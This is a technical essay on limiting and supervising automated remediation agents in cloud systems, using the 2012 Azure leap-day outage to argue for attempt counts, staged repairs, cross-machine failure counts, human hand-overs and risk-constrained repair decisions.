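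Azure Kubernetes Service, Microsoft's managed version of Kubernetes, still repairs nodes through a fixed sequence of steps. According to Microsoft, it reboots an unhealthy node, then reinstalls its operating system and finally, on Linux, redeploys it. It tries this sequence up to three times, which can take an hour, and Microsoft advises customers to investigate any node that is still unhealthy. The service does not repair nodes that never registered as healthy or that are being upgraded, and the first failures on leap day were of two similar kinds.

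The right number of attempts depends on how much harm each one can do. In the SREGym tests, one agent averaged almost four attempts after a wrong diagnosis and often succeeded, so a limit of three might have cut off some successful repairs. An agent can reasonably be allowed more attempts to restart a VM that is already down than to move a healthy one.

A cluster-wide limit is useful only if it is low enough. Cluster API, a tool for managing Kubernetes clusters, gives example settings in *Configure a MachineHealthCheck* that allow repairs while up to 40 per cent of machines are unhealthy. In the earlier model of a 1,000-server cluster, 341 servers had failed by 10:15 PM. That is below 40 per cent, so healing would have continued, and the whole cluster would have been out of use at 11:30 PM.

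Finally, software outside the agent should enforce the agent's limits. On leap day the guest agent had shut down, but the host agent could still count its failures from outside the VM, and the fabric controller could stop healing for the cluster. Tian and colleagues put similar software between the agent and the system in their benchmark. It checks the target of every change and limits the number of changes per session. For most kinds of repair, the agent must also name an incident it has already reported.

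The outside software can use this record to count attempts without relying on the agent's memory. But if the agent can open a new incident after each failure, the count restarts each time, so the software should group failures itself, by affected service and symptom. It should also evaluate all the machines in a request together, which the West US safety check failed to do.

### What to change

Once the agent has called a person, it should stop making changes and only read logs and measurements, leaving healthy VMs where they are. A server that has lost all contact can be an exception because its VMs are probably down already. The agent can try moving one of them and wait for the result.

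When a program is silent, the agent should record the observation, "no contact after 25 minutes", without assuming a cause. It can then look for evidence that distinguishes between the possible causes, such as heartbeats from other VMs on the server, the silent VM's logs, or the result of trying the same start on another server.

A remediation agent should stage its own repairs, even small ones. On leap day, moving one VM first would have exposed the fault with the loss of only that VM. As the earlier calculation showed, an emergency can justify shortening the stages but rarely justifies skipping them entirely.

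The ability to undo a repair helps too. STRATUS, an agent with this ability, had a success rate at least 1.5 times that of earlier agents on two benchmarks, according to *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of research on cloud reliability. But re-creating a VM from scratch cannot be undone once the old copy is gone, so an agent should keep that copy until the new one works or, if it can't, treat the repair as irreversible.

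### Three counts

The 2012 rule had one count for each VM start and one for faulty servers in the cluster. An agent needs three:

| Count | What it includes | Response at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per incident | Every repair tried for one problem, including repairs on replacement machines | Stop repairing and hand over |
| Failures per machine | Every failed start or repair on one server, whichever VM is involved | Send the server no new work; a technician can look at it later |
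| Similar failures across machines | The number of servers, in separate racks, with the same failure within a set period | Stop all moves and call a person at once |

They give different results for a broken server and a shared fault:

| Situation | Attempts per incident | Failures per machine | Similar failures across machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three VMs fail on one broken server; each starts after one move | 1 | 3 | 1 |
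| One VM fails on its first server and, after two moves, on two others | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Cluster API keeps a form of per-incident retry count for the machines that control a cluster. If a machine's replacement also fails, the next repair is retry 1, and if that replacement fails too, the following repair is retry 2. On leap day, by contrast, the host agent on each new server started counting from zero.

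Two of Cluster API's defaults would have made this count ineffective in 2012. Retries continue forever unless an administrator sets a maximum, and a failure more than an hour after the previous repair counts as a new problem. Azure took 75 minutes to declare a server faulty, so every failure would have counted as a new problem. The period for counting retries must be longer than the time the system takes to detect a failure.

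Deciding which failures are similar is harder. If the software compares whole error messages, it will treat two messages that differ only in the server's name as unrelated. If it compares only the word "unhealthy", it will group a failed disk with a date error. A reasonable compromise is to compare the step that failed and the symptom, such as "guest agent made no contact after first start".

Some wrong matches are unavoidable. In the three applications Tian and colleagues tested, 39 to 76 per cent of alerts were compatible with more than one active fault. A damaged customer program could also fail on every server it reached, so the count across machines should include only clean VMs or require failures from at least two customers.

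### Counting outcomes instead of actions

A remediation agent can vary its actions without making progress. On leap day it might have restarted a VM, reinstalled it, given it more memory and moved it to another server, and the guest agent would still not have made contact.

Many loop detectors compare an agent's actions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one that turns each tool call and its settings into a short code (a hash) and reports a loop when the same code appears twice within a set number of steps. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counts a repetition when an agent makes exactly the same call at least three times in a row. Such repetition occurred in 12.4 per cent of one model's test runs and 28.9 per cent of another's, so these detectors catch real failures.

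Checks for repeated identical actions would have missed the leap-day loop, because service healing chose a different server each time it moved a VM. The *Guide* also suggests stopping an agent if its state has not changed for several steps. That would have failed too, because every move changed the VM's location.

The count should therefore increase whenever a repair does not produce the intended result. For a VM, the intended result could be that the guest agent has connected, a network request gets an answer, and both remain true for a set time. Tian and colleagues score repairs in a similar way. In their worked example, a service recovers after a restart but the fault returns, so the agent gets no credit.

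### The leap-day fault with such an agent: a thought experiment

Suppose a remediation agent had been watching the model cluster of 1,000 servers, each running three healthy VMs. The agent and its limits are hypothetical, but the 25-minute timeout is the one Azure used.

| Pacific time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 4:00 PM | A customer's new VM starts on server A, and its guest agent shuts down. |
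| 4:25 PM | The VM times out, and the host agent reinstalls it. The remediation agent records "no contact, cause unknown" and leaves the three healthy VMs on server A alone. It starts one empty test VM on server B, in another rack. |
| 4:50 PM | The VM on server A times out again, and the test VM times out for the first time. Similar failures now affect two machines. The controlling software stops all moves and platform updates in the cluster, and the agent calls a person. |

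With the odds assumed earlier, a shared fault is about eight times as likely at 4:50 PM as all the other explanations combined. The probability of a shared fault is 1 in 10,000, while the explanations without one add up to about 1.2 in 100,000. The most likely of those, at 1 in 100,000, is broken hardware on server A and a chance delay on server B.

One customer's VM would have been down, and no healthy VM would have moved. In the original version, with a threshold of 50 servers, 85 servers and their 255 healthy VMs were affected. In clusters that were being updated, so many first timeouts would have occurred at once that even the test would have been unnecessary.

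The test is safe only if the response to failure changes too. Under the 2012 rule, three timeouts by the test VM would have put server B into Human Investigate and moved its healthy VMs to other servers.

A fixed rule can handle both the test and the stop without AI, and could have done so in 2012. That is an advantage, because current AI agents often settle on the first plausible fault they find and might skip the test. AI would be more useful afterwards, for finding the cause.

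Stopping prolongs some outages. If the two timeouts were a coincidence and a disk then failed elsewhere, its VMs would stay down until someone responded. By the earlier comparison, stopping is still the better choice if a person responds within 30 minutes, because the chance of a shared fault is almost 90 per cent and the break-even point is 2.5 per cent. The agent can help shorten these outages by starting a new test VM from time to time. If the VM starts normally and can reach the network, the person on call has a good reason to allow moves again.

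### What the hand-over must contain

A call for help is more useful if it includes the evidence. The *Guide* recommends that an agent that cannot finish a task explain what it has done and why it stopped, suggest what to do next and preserve its state. For an outage, the hand-over also needs comparisons that help a person narrow down the cause:

| Item | What it might have said on leap day |
|---|---|
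| What is failing, and where | Guest agents in new VMs make no contact on servers A and B, in different racks |
| When it began | First failure at 4:00 PM Pacific time, midnight UTC; the last successful start was shortly before |
| What still works | VMs that started before midnight UTC, including those on the same servers |
| What the agent tried | Reinstalled the VM on server A; started an empty VM on server B; same result |
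| Which software versions are affected | Both the older and the newer guest agent |
| Possible causes | Shared software fault likely; two separate hardware faults very unlikely |
| What has stopped, and how to resume it | All moves and updates in this cluster, with the command to restart them |
| What could get worse | Customers' new deployments will fail; VMs on servers that really break will stay down |

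Failures with both versions of the guest agent would have made the platform update under way that evening an unlikely cause, though engineers would have suspected it. A first failure at exactly midnight UTC would have suggested a date-related bug. To see that both versions were failing, the remediation agent would have had to combine records from several clusters.

The observations should be separate from the agent's interpretation, so that a wrong diagnosis does not mislead the person who takes over.

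In 2012 Microsoft's developers found the date error 83 minutes after the first alarm. If they had been called at 4:50 PM and worked at the same speed, they would have found it at 6:13 PM, 25 minutes sooner. That is a small gain compared with the ten hours it took to repair the first production cluster. The hand-over might also have shortened the 83 minutes, but we can't tell by how much from one outage.

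AI agents can be much faster in tests. Clark and colleagues report that agents took about 2 to 11 minutes on average to reach a diagnosis, depending on the agent, model and conditions. Between 38 and 73 per cent of the diagnoses were correct. The faults were created deliberately in small test systems, so the times are not directly comparable with Microsoft's.

### Repair as a choice under risk

A more formal approach is to let software decide whether to repair at all. Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, give their system four kinds of choice: carry out a repair, escalate to a person, wait for more evidence or deliberately do nothing. The system looks for the decision rule that achieves

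maximum E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)], subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ε

sₜ is the state of the service at step t, and aₜ is the chosen action. The reward r is 1 if the action resolves the incident, 0 if it helps partly or escalates, and negative if it fails. The cost c counts "false remediations", meaning repairs that fail or make matters worse. E is the expected value, and γ gives later steps less weight. The operator chooses ε, the acceptable level of false remediations.

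For each decision, the system:

1. estimates three risks of every possible repair: how many services it could disturb, how likely it is that the repair cannot be undone, and how much five prediction models disagree about its result;
2. rejects any repair that exceeds the limit for even one of these risks;
3. ranks the remaining repairs, partly by the results of similar past incidents; and
4. carries out the best one only if its expected value is higher than that of calling a person.

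Separate limits distinguish repairs that a single score would treat alike. Restarting a database and clearing a cache may each have a 70 per cent chance of success, but the restart can disturb far more services and is much harder to reverse. In one test, the payment service lost its connection to part of the network. A standard runbook, a list of set repairs for known faults, called for a restart that could have corrupted payments in progress. The new system rejected the restart as too hard to undo and instead closed the service's connections in an orderly way, which resolved the incident in 52 seconds.

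Dai and colleagues tested the method on Train Ticket, a demonstration booking application with 41 services. They created 1,664 incidents of 11 types, each with a known cause in a single service. The system learned from records of a simulated operator.

| Method | Incidents resolved | False repairs | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard runbook | 76.1% | 18.3% | 0% |
| Language model without a risk check | 72.4% | 21.4% | 0% |
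| New method with a fixed escalation threshold | 77.9% | 12.4% | 43.8% |
| New method without the risk limits | 73.1% | 20.1% | 3.8% |
| Full new method | 78.6% | 11.2% | 36.5% |

The risk limits clearly reduced false repairs. The gain in resolved incidents is less impressive because the total includes incidents that people resolved after escalation, and the runbook never escalated. When the full method and the fixed-threshold version were both adjusted to escalate about 34 per cent of decisions, the full method still had a lower rate of false repairs, at 11.4 per cent against 14.1 per cent.

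The system sometimes exceeded ε, its limit on false repairs. The false-repair rate was 11.2 per cent with a limit of 10 per cent, and 7.8 per cent with a limit of 5 per cent. The setting therefore influences the rate but does not guarantee that it stays within the limit.

The experiment did not test a fault like the one on leap day. Each repair ran in its own copy of the application, which the researchers then reset, so no fault could spread from one machine to another. The method might well have approved the first VM moves in 2012, because such moves had normally worked and five models trained on that history would probably have agreed that they would work again. Only the method's limit on irreversible repairs might have stopped those moves.

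The method also tries to avoid overloading the people on call, which is a serious concern. Tian and colleagues found that one agent made 3.9 reporting calls per two-minute session early in the test and 35.5 later, as faults accumulated. If each report had gone to a person, the important ones would have been hard to find.

Dai and colleagues respond by having their system escalate less often when people are busy. At 80 per cent of the maximum load, it escalated 2.8 per cent of decisions, compared with 7.2 per cent for the fixed threshold. This is sensible for unrelated faults, but in a shared failure the fault itself keeps people busy, so the system would escalate least often when stopping is most important.

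The count of similar failures across machines should therefore override any such rule. Grouping failures this way also saves attention, because a hundred servers with the same failure produce one call. At the odds in the thought experiment, a cloud that started 10,000 VMs a day would make a mistaken call about once every eight days. Failures confined to one machine can wait for working hours, as they did in Autopilot.

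### Would a more accurate agent need fewer limits?

An agent that diagnoses most faults correctly will attempt fewer harmful repairs, and strict limits may then prevent more good repairs than bad ones. Some results from live services are encouraging. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* reports that an agent called XiHe helped with more than 3,000 incidents in a year at 94.6 per cent accuracy. Another, DualLane, reached 96.5 per cent in offline tests, but its developers reported 7.1 per cent agent-induced errors after more than a year in use. The review cautions that every such report comes from the company that built the agent, and that nobody has independently repeated the results.

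High average accuracy is not enough if the remaining errors occur together. Suppose seven clusters have the same fault, and each has an agent that misdiagnoses 5 per cent of faults. If the agents' errors were independent, the chance that all seven were wrong would be less than one in a billion. If all seven use the same model and see the same evidence, that chance could be close to 5 per cent.

Models tend to make the same mistakes, even when different companies built them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors, so better models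 may not solve the problem.

A model's confidence does not reliably identify these cases. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models got six of them wrong, and when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model shared a wrong answer, both tended to be confident. The sample is small, and none of these three studies concerns outages. The closest evidence from repair tests comes from SREGym, where three agents missed the faulty disk in all nine runs.

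Malik's system requires several model runs to agree on important decisions. Their agreement is weak evidence that a diagnosis is right, because one hidden fault can produce the same answer in every run, just as one fault can cause three timeouts on the same server. A test on a second server is better evidence because its result does not depend on the model's reasoning.

Malik also gives agents more authority after a sustained period of good results, measured by success rate, unnecessary repairs, reversals and how often people overrule the agent. Good results are a reasonable basis for relaxing limits on attempts at familiar, isolated faults, but a poor reason to relax the limit on similar failures across machines. Service healing could have built up an excellent record on broken servers before 29 February 2012, and nobody could have predicted from that record how it would handle a fault in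 every new VM.
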